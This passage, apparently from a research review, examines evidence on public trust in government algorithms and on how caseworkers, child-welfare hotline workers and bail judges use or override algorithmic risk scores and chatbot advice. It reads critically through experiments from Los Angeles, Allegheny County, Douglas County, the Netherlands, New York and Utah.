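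*Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2019) reports experiments on forecasts of political events and reoffending. The American participants trusted an algorithm's advice more than advice from other sources, even when the researchers told them that humans were just as good at the task. This preference does no harm if humans are just as good, but it suggests that people favour algorithms for some reason other than accuracy and might keep doing so if humans were slightly better.

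The difference may be because Kennedy and colleagues' participants received advice they could ignore, while Treyger and colleagues asked about decisions that could take away someone's income. The task also seems to matter. The Germans expected a hiring algorithm to overlook 4.6 fewer suitable applicants per 100 than a personnel manager would, but they expected an algorithm that judged people's health habits to make slightly more mistakes than a human expert.

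Treyger and colleagues also found that people with more exposure to algorithmic decisions were more sceptical of them. In Britain, weekly users of AI tools were less likely than non-users to see AI as a risk to society. These findings are compatible if the first concerns decisions made about people, such as an algorithm rejecting a job application, and the second concerns everyday uses, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe.

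How people see an algorithm depends on the alternative they compare it with, which isn't always an official's judgment. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, described a school district that had too few tutors and was considering an algorithm to predict which pupils were likely to repeat ninth grade. Among 4,378 American parents, 81% thought the algorithm fairer than a lottery, but only 54% thought it fairer than letting school counsellors decide. Across all the alternatives, 63% thought the algorithm fairer.

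Johnson and Zhang then told every parent about a serious fault in the algorithm. The algorithm had no previous school records for children who had moved, so it wrongly rated them as having little need and never recommended a tutor for them. Many of these children came from poorer families. After reading this, 43% of parents said the district should use the algorithm.

The fall from 63% to 43% may partly reflect a change in the question. The first question asked which method was fairer, and the second asked which the district should use. Every parent read the bad news before answering the second question, so we can't tell how much of the fall was a response to errors.

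Among parents who had first called the algorithm fairer, about 44% of those with a high-school education or less later rejected it, compared with 34% of college graduates. Parents earning less than $30,000 were also more likely to reject it than those earning over $100,000. People therefore seem to respond more strongly to an error that could affect families like theirs. An average error rate would have hidden this error, because the algorithm worked well for children who had stayed in the district.

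Most of the parents who had called the algorithm fairer still wanted the district to use it. They could have been right, but they couldn't work out which method made fewer mistakes because Johnson and Zhang didn't tell them how many children the fault affected or how many needy children the counsellors would have missed.

### One failure and the next system

Citizens are more likely to hear about a disaster in the news than to read an error rate. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that such news could reduce trust in algorithms more than trust in officials. However, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites later work in which people didn't penalise an algorithm more than a person if the algorithm could learn.

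Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments could choose whether an algorithm or a person decided, but benefit claimants usually can't. Longoni and colleagues therefore studied what people conclude about other systems after one has failed. In one experiment, 205 Americans read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, which was true, and half read that a person had.

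The participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get disability benefits wrong in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was also about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In a further study, people who did well on a 16-question test about AI generalised just as much as those who did badly.

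Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are all alike. When they told participants that states use different contractors and have algorithms with little in common, the gap between algorithms and people shrank from 0.89 to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation, though they came close to telling participants what to answer.

The researchers call the effect overgeneralisation and argue that agencies' algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, because different contractors or the agencies themselves build them. But agencies sometimes share a tool. COMPAS is widely used, so a fault in it could affect defendants in many courts. Someone in Kentucky who reads about Arkansas can't easily find out whether her state uses the same software. People can learn very little from one clerk's mistakes about a clerk in another state,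 so it may be reasonable to infer more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. The experiments can't show whether half a point is too much, because nobody measured how reliable the second system was.

A reliable system could still lose public trust because an algorithm failed in another state. In a study of 201 parents and expectant parents, one group read about a failed algorithm and considered claiming benefits if their own state used an algorithm. Another group read about a failed official and expected an official to handle their claim. The first group said they would be less likely to claim, by about one point on a seven-point scale for family benefits and half a point for disability benefits. If people act on such answers, some will lose money they are entitled to. But the participants were imagining a need they might not have, minutes after reading about a failure, and real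 hardship could easily outweigh their doubts.

The effect may also fade, or depend on people seeing the next system as similar. Six years after Robodebt ended, Australians were more confident than average about government AI. The machine operators in Lee and See's review, who had direct experience of several controllers, didn't generalise from one to another. People may generalise more from news stories because they have no other information.

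Trust also depends on which mistakes people hear about. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study which found that people expect AI to struggle with whatever humans find difficult, so they conclude too much from a failure on an easy task or a success on a hard one. For example, people who read that New York's chatbot got a simple question about workers' tips wrong may have concluded that it was useless. People may also trust a chatbot too much because it writes an impressive legal letter, even if it then gets someone's food stamp entitlement wrong.

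### What a decisive study would vary

Citizens respond to accuracy, but how strongly depends on how they learn about it. In the British experiment, replacing an 80% accurate system with a 99% accurate one raised the share of people choosing it by 11 to 18 percentage points. In the German experiment, people saw a single accuracy figure with nothing to compare it to, and a much larger improvement changed support by 2 or 3 points out of 100. Outside experiments, few people see even one accuracy figure. The weak link between trust and reliability could therefore be mostly due to a lack of usable information, or people could have the information and still judge the agency rather than the system. The existing studies can't separate these explanations because none randomly varied both the system's accuracy and the agency's reputation.

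A better study could use the two fraud detectors described earlier, whose flags are right 16% and 69% of the time. Researchers would randomly assign each respondent to one detector and to an agency that either corrects its mistakes promptly or takes two years, then ask how much the respondent trusts that detector. If trust depended mainly on reliability, respondents would trust the better detector much more in both agencies. If it depended mainly on the institution, they would trust the prompt agency's worse detector more than the slow agency's better one.

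Half of the respondents should also see how often officials are right when they choose cases without the detector. This would give them a point of comparison that the Germans lacked, though each would still judge only one detector. If the comparison helped them tell good detectors from bad ones, agencies could offer citizens the same help by publishing officials' error rates next to the software's. The researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group they compare to reliably detect an effect as small as the German one.

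The figures should describe an error that people can picture. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an experiment on recruitment software, expressed accuracy as the share of qualified applicants whom the software wrongly rejected. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) instead gave respondents the number of passengers that a screening system flagged, with up to 30 false alarms and no more than four real criminals, and illustrated these numbers with artificial passport photographs. A fraud study could randomly assign respondents to either format, since someone unconcerned by a 10% false positive rate may react differently to 9,800 honest claimants being wrongly flagged.

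Researchers should also keep participants who forget the accuracy figures in their samples. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) recruited 493 participants and excluded 52 because they couldn't pick out the model's accuracy from six options after the task. That makes sense in a study of how people use the number, but a government that publishes an error rate has to consider citizens who don't remember it. Asking respondents again a month later would show how many still know which detector was better, and whether they still trust it more.

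Finally, some respondents should read about a failure in another state before judging their own state's detector. If a good local record protected trust in the detector, agencies with reliable systems would have a strong reason to publish their error rates before the next scandal. If it didn't, other agencies' mistakes could still damage trust in even reliable systems.

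## Whether caseworkers can tell good advice from bad

Unlike most citizens, officials who use a government system may see its answers or scores every day. They also know the rules and often the people concerned, so they are better placed than anyone to learn when to follow the system and when to ignore it. Caseworkers in a Los Angeles experiment could hardly do this, but workers at the Allegheny County child welfare hotline seem to have done much better, at least with one kind of error.

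### Chatbot advice on food stamps

Gosciak and colleagues gave 45 of their multiple-choice questions about food stamps to each of 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question, and the researchers set how many suggestions were right, from 24 of the 45 (53%) to all of them. Language models had written the suggestions in advance and experts had checked them, so the researchers knew which ones were wrong.

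| Chatbot's accuracy | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the weakest chatbots improved caseworkers' scores a little, and better ones improved them more because the suggestions caseworkers accepted were more often right. Caseworkers didn't recognise the better advice, though. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it really was was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often, and their rate of agreement didn't change noticeably between the first question and the last.

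Caseworkers who rated their chatbot as accurate scored higher than those who doubted it. The design of the experiment explains this result, so it isn't evidence of good judgment. Even the worst chatbot was right 53% of the time, slightly more often than caseworkers working alone, so almost any caseworker would gain by agreeing with the chatbot more often. If some of the chatbots had been right only 20% of the time, the caseworkers who trusted them would probably have done worst.

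### Too much reliance and too little

Caseworkers' accuracy rose in line with the chatbot's until the chatbot was about 80% accurate, then lagged behind it. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", where people consistently do worse than the AI because they reject some of its right answers. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right could have scored 100% by copying it, but on hard questions they averaged 65%, still about three times the control group's 22%.

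It is less certain that the caseworkers' accuracy levelled off. It rose by 3 points between the middle group of chatbots and the best group, but the standard errors imply that the true change could be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 10. A simpler pattern, with no levelling off, would also leave caseworkers less accurate than a good chatbot. If a caseworker accepts 70% of suggestions whatever their quality, which is roughly what the caseworkers said they did, and answers the other questions as if she had seen no advice, each 10-point rise in the chatbot's accuracy adds 7 points to hers. Her accuracy keeps rising, but the chatbot's rises faster. Either way, caseworkers who were shown nearly perfect advice got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

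The same caseworkers also followed bad advice. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had plausible wrong suggestions to show some of them. The control group answered 38% of these questions correctly. A right suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to about 20%, which is no better than guessing. On easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of that drop is uncertain, but many caseworkers clearly answered wrongly when they would otherwise have been right.

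A group can therefore rely on a system too much and too little at the same time. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions like these and gets 90 right. At the rates above, a caseworker using it would make about 32 mistakes. In about 24 of them, the chatbot would have given her the right answer. In the other eight, its answer would have been wrong, though she would have got about six of those questions wrong without any advice.

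So most of the caseworker's mistakes come from rejecting good advice, even though she is very poor at resisting bad advice. With a chatbot that got only 60 of the 100 right, she would make about 16 mistakes after right advice and 32 after wrong advice. Telling staff to be more sceptical might prevent some mistakes after wrong advice but cause more after right advice. Whether this reduces mistakes overall depends on how accurate the chatbot is, which the caseworkers couldn't judge.

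These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. Government eligibility staff have more training on food stamps and cover fewer programs, so they might catch more errors. Only 4% of the participants said they were very familiar with the material. The question format also matters. Nava's chatbot got 85% of the questions right when they were multiple-choice, but 76% when it had to answer the same questions in its own words.

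About 37% of participants failed an attention check that required them to choose an answer they would not normally pick. The results were similar among those who passed, so carelessness can't explain them. Participants spent a median of 37 seconds on a question with the chatbot and 38 seconds without it, which also suggests that they weren't just accepting its answers without thought.

The test probably made errors harder to spot than they would be at work, because the researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestions and asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. With the policy manual open, the caseworkers could have checked the suggestions. But they would first have had to suspect an error, and they seldom did, even on questions that most of their colleagues could answer unaided.

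### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

Workers didn't know about the glitch that made some of the Allegheny hotline's risk scores wrong, so it offers a test of their judgment in real decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score on the worker's screen for each call (the shown score) with the score the tool would have produced from the correct data (the assessed score). If workers had simply followed the shown score, two calls that both showed a 13 would have been equally likely to lead to an investigation, whatever their assessed scores.

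Among calls with a shown score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of those with underestimated scores for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings suggest that the workers were right. More than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores in this range went on to receive services from the county, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. According to Allegheny County (2024), investigators never see the score, so it can't have influenced their conclusions.

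The screen flagged calls with a removal score of 18 or more, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Even so, only 66% of flagged calls led to an investigation. The share was 57% among calls flagged by mistake, so workers and supervisors followed wrong flags less often than flags in general.

The caseworkers also seem to have made up for flags that were wrongly missing. Calls that should have been flagged were about equally likely to be investigated whether or not the flag appeared, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low. This is very different from the Los Angeles result, where caseworkers given wrong advice did no better than guessing.

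### Second thoughts about Allegheny

In a 2022 reanalysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues controlled for the month, the type of allegation and the worker who took the call. They still found that workers didn't overlook children merely because the score was too low, but they also found reasons for caution.

The errors were not random, since the researchers could partly predict the size of the error in a case's score from the case's other characteristics. This makes sense, because a query that wrongly returns a zero distorts the score most for a family with a long record. Such a family may also have been in more trouble than another family with the same assessed score. In the reanalysis, calls with underestimated scores were more likely to lead to services than correctly scored calls with the same assessed score. The workers therefore probably recognised a dangerous situation, without necessarily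 realising that the score was wrong. Whether they realised it makes no difference to the child, but workers might do less well with random errors.

The evidence about mistaken flags is much weaker. The reanalysis found only 41 wrongly flagged calls, so the 57% could easily be off by 15 points. Workers investigated these calls less often than correctly flagged ones, but apparently more often than similar calls with no flag. The extra investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but they still see a slight tendency towards automation bias when a flag appeared. Workers may well have been good at noticing danger that the tool had missed but poor at dismissing its false alarms.

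A later study of the same hotline, Cheng and Chouldechova's *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), offers similar evidence. It compared calls for which caseworkers saw the same score and the recorded details were similar. An investigation was 12 percentage points more likely if the score was an underestimate than if it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely if it was an overestimate, so Cheng and Chouldechova describe overestimates as "sticky".

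They also asked whether experience helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that it might, because many workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Of the 76 workers in the study, 11 had handled large numbers of calls both before and after the tool was introduced. These 11 were no better at compensating for wrong scores than newer or temporary staff. New permanent staff followed the score somewhat more closely than the experienced workers. For new permanent staff, the chance of an investigation differed by about 21 percentage points between otherwise similar calls with scores of 1 and 20, compared with about 15 points for experienced workers.

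Both differences are small for a score that covers the whole range from lowest to highest risk. This affects how we should read the Allegheny results, because a worker who ignored the score would also investigate more of the underestimated calls, based on the call itself and the family's records. She would appear to be good at detecting wrong scores without ever having considered whether a score was wrong.

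The workers paid some attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the highest-risk calls, up from 58%, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they seem to have treated the score as one modest piece of evidence among several. This protects children when the score is wrong, but may harm them when the score is right and the worker's impression is wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova say they didn't measure whether following the score more closely led to better decisions.

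Workers' independence narrowed the racial gap in investigations. After the tool's introduction, 62% of calls involving Black children led to an investigation, compared with 53% of other calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate that if the county had investigated the same number of calls, starting with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. The smaller gap means that workers weren't selectively following the tool when it rated Black families as risky, though it doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

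### Deferring to an algorithm or to an expert

Some of what looks like deference to a machine may be deference to expert advice of any kind. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, separated the two in three Dutch experiments. Participants imagined they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. They read a short written evaluation of each teacher and saw a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers told a random subset of participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and told the rest that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate.

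The teacher with the lowest score was never the one with the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

| Participants | Dropped the lowest-scored teacher, algorithm's score | Dropped the lowest-scored teacher, consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

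In the first two experiments, the source of the score made no real difference. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants. This experiment took place a month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, and a third of the civil servants brought up the affair when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Among those who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

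Few people deferred to the algorithm, but the experiments can't show whether that was good oversight, because the task had no right answer. Most participants probably dismissed the wrong teacher if the scores really were 95% accurate, but chose well if the written evaluations were better evidence. Participants treated an algorithm and a consultant alike, but they could have trusted both too much or too little. The scores were also equally accurate for everyone, so participants had no chance to tell good scores from bad ones.

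The second and third experiments also tested for selective adherence, here meaning a tendency to follow advice more often when it fits an ethnic stereotype. The teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch one for others. In the second experiment, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent dropped her when her surname was Moroccan, compared with 8.6% when it was Dutch.

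This result is weak evidence in arguments about biased algorithms. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes beforehand which group would fare worse. Most of the difference came from people who thought consultants had produced the scores. They dropped the teacher 12.9% of the time when the name was Moroccan and 6.2% when it was Dutch. Among people who thought an algorithm had produced the scores, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that this contrast between the two groups may be due to chance, but a gap of one percentage point is little reason to think that people used the algorithm's advice to justify a prejudice.

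The civil servants did the reverse, dropping the teacher 5.0% of the time when the name was Moroccan and 8.3% when it was Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the benefits affair had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that they may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, particularly as the survey panel had links to the government. Officials may also be less careful after dozens of real cases in a day than they were in the survey.

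### Caseworkers talking about a score

Experiments and case records show what people decided but not how they reasoned about the advice. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment and decided which ones the county should investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Those teams formed their own view before opening the score.

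The researchers never saw a team question a score that supported its decision. This is better evidence of selective adherence in the broad sense than the Dutch experiments provide, although it concerns caseworkers' own judgment of a case and not ethnic stereotypes. It also means that the score could not help the team catch its mistake when both were wrong in the same direction.

Teams didn't find scores in the middle of the range useful. One caseworker said she didn't know what a 12 meant. Next to each score, the screen displayed the percentage of children with that score who were later removed, but the teams never discussed these percentages. Fewer than 5% of children with scores below 9 were removed within two years, and even among children with a score of 20, only 35% were.

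When a score differed from their own judgment, the teams usually explained why the tool must be wrong. Some of their reasons were good. The tool didn't use the latest report, so it couldn't take account of a new injury or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. But caseworkers also wrongly assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score. This tool, unlike the one in Allegheny, didn't use criminal records, so an old conviction was no reason to dismiss a high score.

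Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a decision. In both, the team had decided to take no action but reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 and 20). Across all the reports, the study found no significant relationship between scores and decisions.

The lack of a clear relationship between the teams' decisions and the tool's predictions is odd, because two competent assessments of the same risk should agree fairly often even if neither influences the other. The sample was small enough that it could have missed a moderate relationship. The teams were also judging something somewhat different from what the tool predicted, since a frightening report about a family with no history can justify an investigation even if the child is unlikely to be removed within two years. Nobody checked which reports deserved investigation, so we can't say how much useful advice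 the teams ignored. The teams may also have behaved differently because they knew researchers were recording them.

### What happened to the children

Outcomes for the people served are a better test of whether workers use advice well. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which some workers had an algorithm to help them choose which child protection reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower when workers had the algorithm. Disadvantaged groups benefited most, and the agency surveilled Black children less.

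Grimon and Mills report that the workers looked more carefully at complementary information that the algorithm emphasised. This, rather than deference to the algorithm, apparently produced the result. A score can help a worker even if she ends up disagreeing with it, for example by prompting her to read a record she would have skipped. A study that counted only how often workers agreed with the tool would miss this benefit.

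Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* also found an effect in a trial covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. There were fewer reports of maltreatment afterwards, but some of that reduction could reflect the extra placements, as neighbours and teachers have less reason to report a family whose child is in foster care. Injuries that need hospital treatment are a more convincing measure, because recording them depends less on who is watching the family.

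These trials are good evidence that child protection workers can use algorithmic advice, but they don't show that the workers could tell when it was wrong. The students in Skitka's flight simulator also did better overall with an automated aid, even though they followed most of its wrong instructions. To test this in a field trial, researchers would need to know which scores were wrong, as they did by accident in Allegheny.

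### Why some workers did better than others

Allegheny workers had more information than the Los Angeles caseworkers. They had heard the call and could open the family's records in a separate database, which held the correct figures even while the score was using zeros. They could therefore judge the risk from evidence the glitch hadn't affected. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only the question, the suggestion and their memory. When a persuasive suggestion contradicted something they half remembered, they had no other source to check.

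This may also explain why Allegheny workers handled low scores better than high ones. If a score is too low, the worker may find something alarming, such as a recent injury. She finds nothing alarming when a score is too high, but the score may reflect something she missed, so to reject it she has to trust that nothing is there. Fraud investigators have the same problem when someone is wrongly flagged, as do police officers when a face match is wrong and the suspect has no alibi.

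Extra knowledge helps only if the worker knows what the system has already taken into account. The Douglas County teams knew a lot about the families but not much about the tool, and some caseworkers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials. They could always find a reason to keep their original decision, but sometimes the reason didn't apply.

People can hardly learn which advice to trust if they never find out which advice was right. Gosciak and colleagues don't describe giving the caseworkers any results between questions, and the rate at which caseworkers agreed with the advice stayed the same throughout. Child protection workers have a similar problem over a much longer period. A prediction about the next two years can't be checked right away, and the worker who took the call may have left by the time the outcome is known, since 49 of the 76 workers in the Allegheny data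 were temporary.

Feedback might not be enough by itself. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, feedback made people less willing to use a model that forecast better than they did. People remember an error more easily than a long run of adequate answers. A running total, such as "right in 85 of the last 100 cases we checked", might help more than a series of individual results, though none of these studies tried it.

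In the three settings, the workers who took longest seemed to judge the advice best. The Los Angeles caseworkers spent well under a minute on each question, Douglas County teams averaged 12 minutes per report, and an Allegheny call took 25 to 35 minutes from start to finish. The settings differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely more on automated advice.

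If caseworkers need time to catch a score's errors, an agency can easily lose that safeguard by giving them more work. Suppose it introduces a score, finds that its staff catch the errors, and then doubles the number of calls each of them handles because the score has made the work easier. The staff may stop catching errors, and the original evaluation will no longer describe what they do.

A Los Angeles caseworker could reject a suggestion with one click, and a Douglas County team could ignore a score without asking anyone. In Allegheny, rejecting the highest scores required a supervisor's approval, and the reanalysis found signs of automation bias with these scores. The small number of wrong flags makes this uncertain, but the approval requirement is a plausible explanation. A worker who is only fairly sure that a family is safe may not think it worth making the case to her supervisor.

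Some of the pressure to follow the score is informal. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would see the score and overturn its decision to take no action. Investigating a safe family wastes some time and frightens the parents, but an official who dismisses a high score may have to explain herself to an inquiry if a child is later hurt. This would make workers more willing to add an investigation than to cancel one, and both of the decisions that changed in Douglas County added one.

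Caution alone can't explain the Allegheny result. Workers who were merely cautious would have investigated more of the calls with a displayed score of 13, whether or not that score was too low. The Allegheny workers investigated the calls with underestimated scores about twice as often as the rest, so they must have been able to tell many of the dangerous cases from the others. A rule that makes high scores hard to reject still lets workers use this ability when a score is too low, but it hinders them when a score is too high, which is the error innocent families most need them to catch.

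## How judges use and override risk assessments

Judges can reject a risk score more easily than Allegheny's hotline workers could. In Kentucky, a judge who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give a reason over the phone, and "flight risk" was enough. Courts also record what the tool recommended, what the judge decided and much of what the defendant did afterwards, so researchers can study overrides in a great many cases.

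### What the tools predict and recommend

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. She can release him on his own recognisance, meaning without asking for money, or require supervision. She can also set bail, a sum he must deposit before he goes free, or detain him. A pretrial risk assessment estimates how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested again if she releases him.

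Dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts from their criminal history (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026). It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction sets its own formula for turning these scores into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail.

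The recommendation therefore depends on a policy choice as well as a prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky made that choice. Its tool gave each defendant up to 24 points, and from June 2011 state law recommended release without money bail for everyone with fewer than 14. That covered 90% of cases, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. A cutoff of about 4 points would have matched what judges already did. A Kentucky judge could believe every prediction and still reject most of the recommendations because she was less willing than the legislature to take risks.

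### How often judges depart from the recommendation

New York City's tool predicts only whether people will return to court. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. In the table, "release" means release on recognisance, without bail or supervision.

| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges granted release | Judges followed a release recommendation |
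|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% |

Judges sometimes rejected a release recommendation without jailing the defendant. When the tool recommended release in violent felony cases, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time. They rejected the recommendation in another 29% of these cases, nearly always choosing supervised release instead.

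Judges and the tool also seem to have ranked defendants in a broadly similar order. The figures imply that judges released 30% of the violent felony defendants whom the tool recommended for release, but only about 6% of those it did not. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how much risk to accept.

Among people the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every court date. That figure leaves out the people judges held, who might have been less likely to return to court. But Goh and colleagues report that a violent felony charge does not predict lower attendance, either in New York City or elsewhere in the state. If so, judges had no good statistical reason to trust the recommendation so much less when the charge was violent.

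The tool recommended release for 87% of Black people, 88% of Hispanic people and 85% of white people. In violent felony cases, judges followed that recommendation for 26% of Black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants. The gap between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 percentage points to 9 after the researchers adjusted for criminal history, housing and other factors. They argue that judges count old convictions and unstable housing twice, since the score already includes both. The remaining 9 points could reflect bias, or case details that the data don't record.

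Where a person was arrested mattered even more. Judges in the Bronx followed 72% of release recommendations in nonviolent felony cases, while those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed about 40%. All four boroughs use the same tool, so how well it works is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Goh and colleagues can't tell whether the judges looked at the recommendation. Two randomised trials of the PSA avoid this problem, because judges saw the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random, and the researchers worked out what it would have been in the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, and Imai and colleagues cover 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The percentages below are shares of all the cases in each group.

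| | Judge harsher than the PSA | Judge more lenient than the PSA | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, recommendation hidden | 9.4% | 20.7% | 30.1% |
| Dane County, recommendation shown | 7.4% | 17.1% | 24.5% |
| Utah, recommendation hidden | 52.7% | 5.0% | 57.7% |
| Utah, recommendation shown | 46.1% | 5.6% | 51.7% |

In both places, showing judges the tool's recommendation reduced their disagreement with it by about six cases in 100. Most of the agreement would have happened anyway, so a study that only counted how often judges "followed" the tool would greatly exaggerate its influence.

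The two trials used the same scores, yet judges in Wisconsin were usually more lenient than the recommendation and judges in Utah were much harsher. Local formulas and habits must explain most of this difference. A judge's override rate is therefore a poor measure of whether she trusts the predictions, and it doesn't show whether her overrides are right.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

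The argument that judges should defer more to algorithms draws heavily on the 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues. According to Albright, they found that letting an algorithm decide could cut the jail population by 42% without any increase in crime. That result compares an algorithm working alone with judges working alone. In practice, judges nearly always make the final decision, so it matters more whether their overrides improve on the algorithm's advice.

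*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's risk assessment tool recommended release in 84% of cases and detention in 16%. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations.

A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did, which is a policy choice, or because she disagrees with it about which defendants are risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would make if it released the same share of defendants.

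Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. Suppose also that if she had released the 80 defendants with the lowest algorithmic risk scores, 12 would have done so, or 15%. She would have had less misconduct by using the scores to choose the same number of people. If she had agreed with the algorithm's ranking and differed from the tool's designers only in being stricter, she would have released those same 80 people and had the same 15% misconduct rate.

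The judge detained some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release, so nobody knows what they would have done if freed. This is the selective labels problem again. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers address it by comparing strict and lenient judges, since rotating shifts assign defendants to judges largely by chance.

For each cutoff, the researchers take the defendants with scores up to that level, plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, and extend a line through the points to where a judge would release everyone in the group. The misconduct rate there is their estimate for the algorithm at that cutoff. The estimate is 13.8% for defendants whom the tool recommended for release and 14.7% for all defendants. By repeating this for a range of cutoffs, they get a figure for the algorithm at each judge's release rate. They then correct for chance, since a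 judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck.

On average, the rate of defendant misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that 69% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

The comparison with chance is the weaker result. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released got into trouble. If 14.7% of all defendants would have got into trouble had everyone been released, the rate among those detained would have been only about 9%. That would be surprisingly low, because about two-fifths of detained defendants had scores high enough for a detention recommendation, and released defendants with high scores got into trouble much more often than others. The 14.7% estimate has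 a standard error of one percentage point, so the detained group's true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%, and the judges may well have done somewhat better than chance.

The comparison with the algorithm rests on the same kind of extrapolation, but it held up better when the researchers tested it. In one test, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crime gave similar results. The finding may not apply to judges elsewhere, because this city built its tool from local data and kept updating it.

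### What the better judges did differently

The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others. They were no more experienced, and their sex, race and politics made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to beat the algorithm. The difference in skill seems to be real, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

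Both groups made similar use of the facts the tool used. Angelova and colleagues therefore think the difference comes from how judges used other information. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They also set money bail more often. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's ability to pay.

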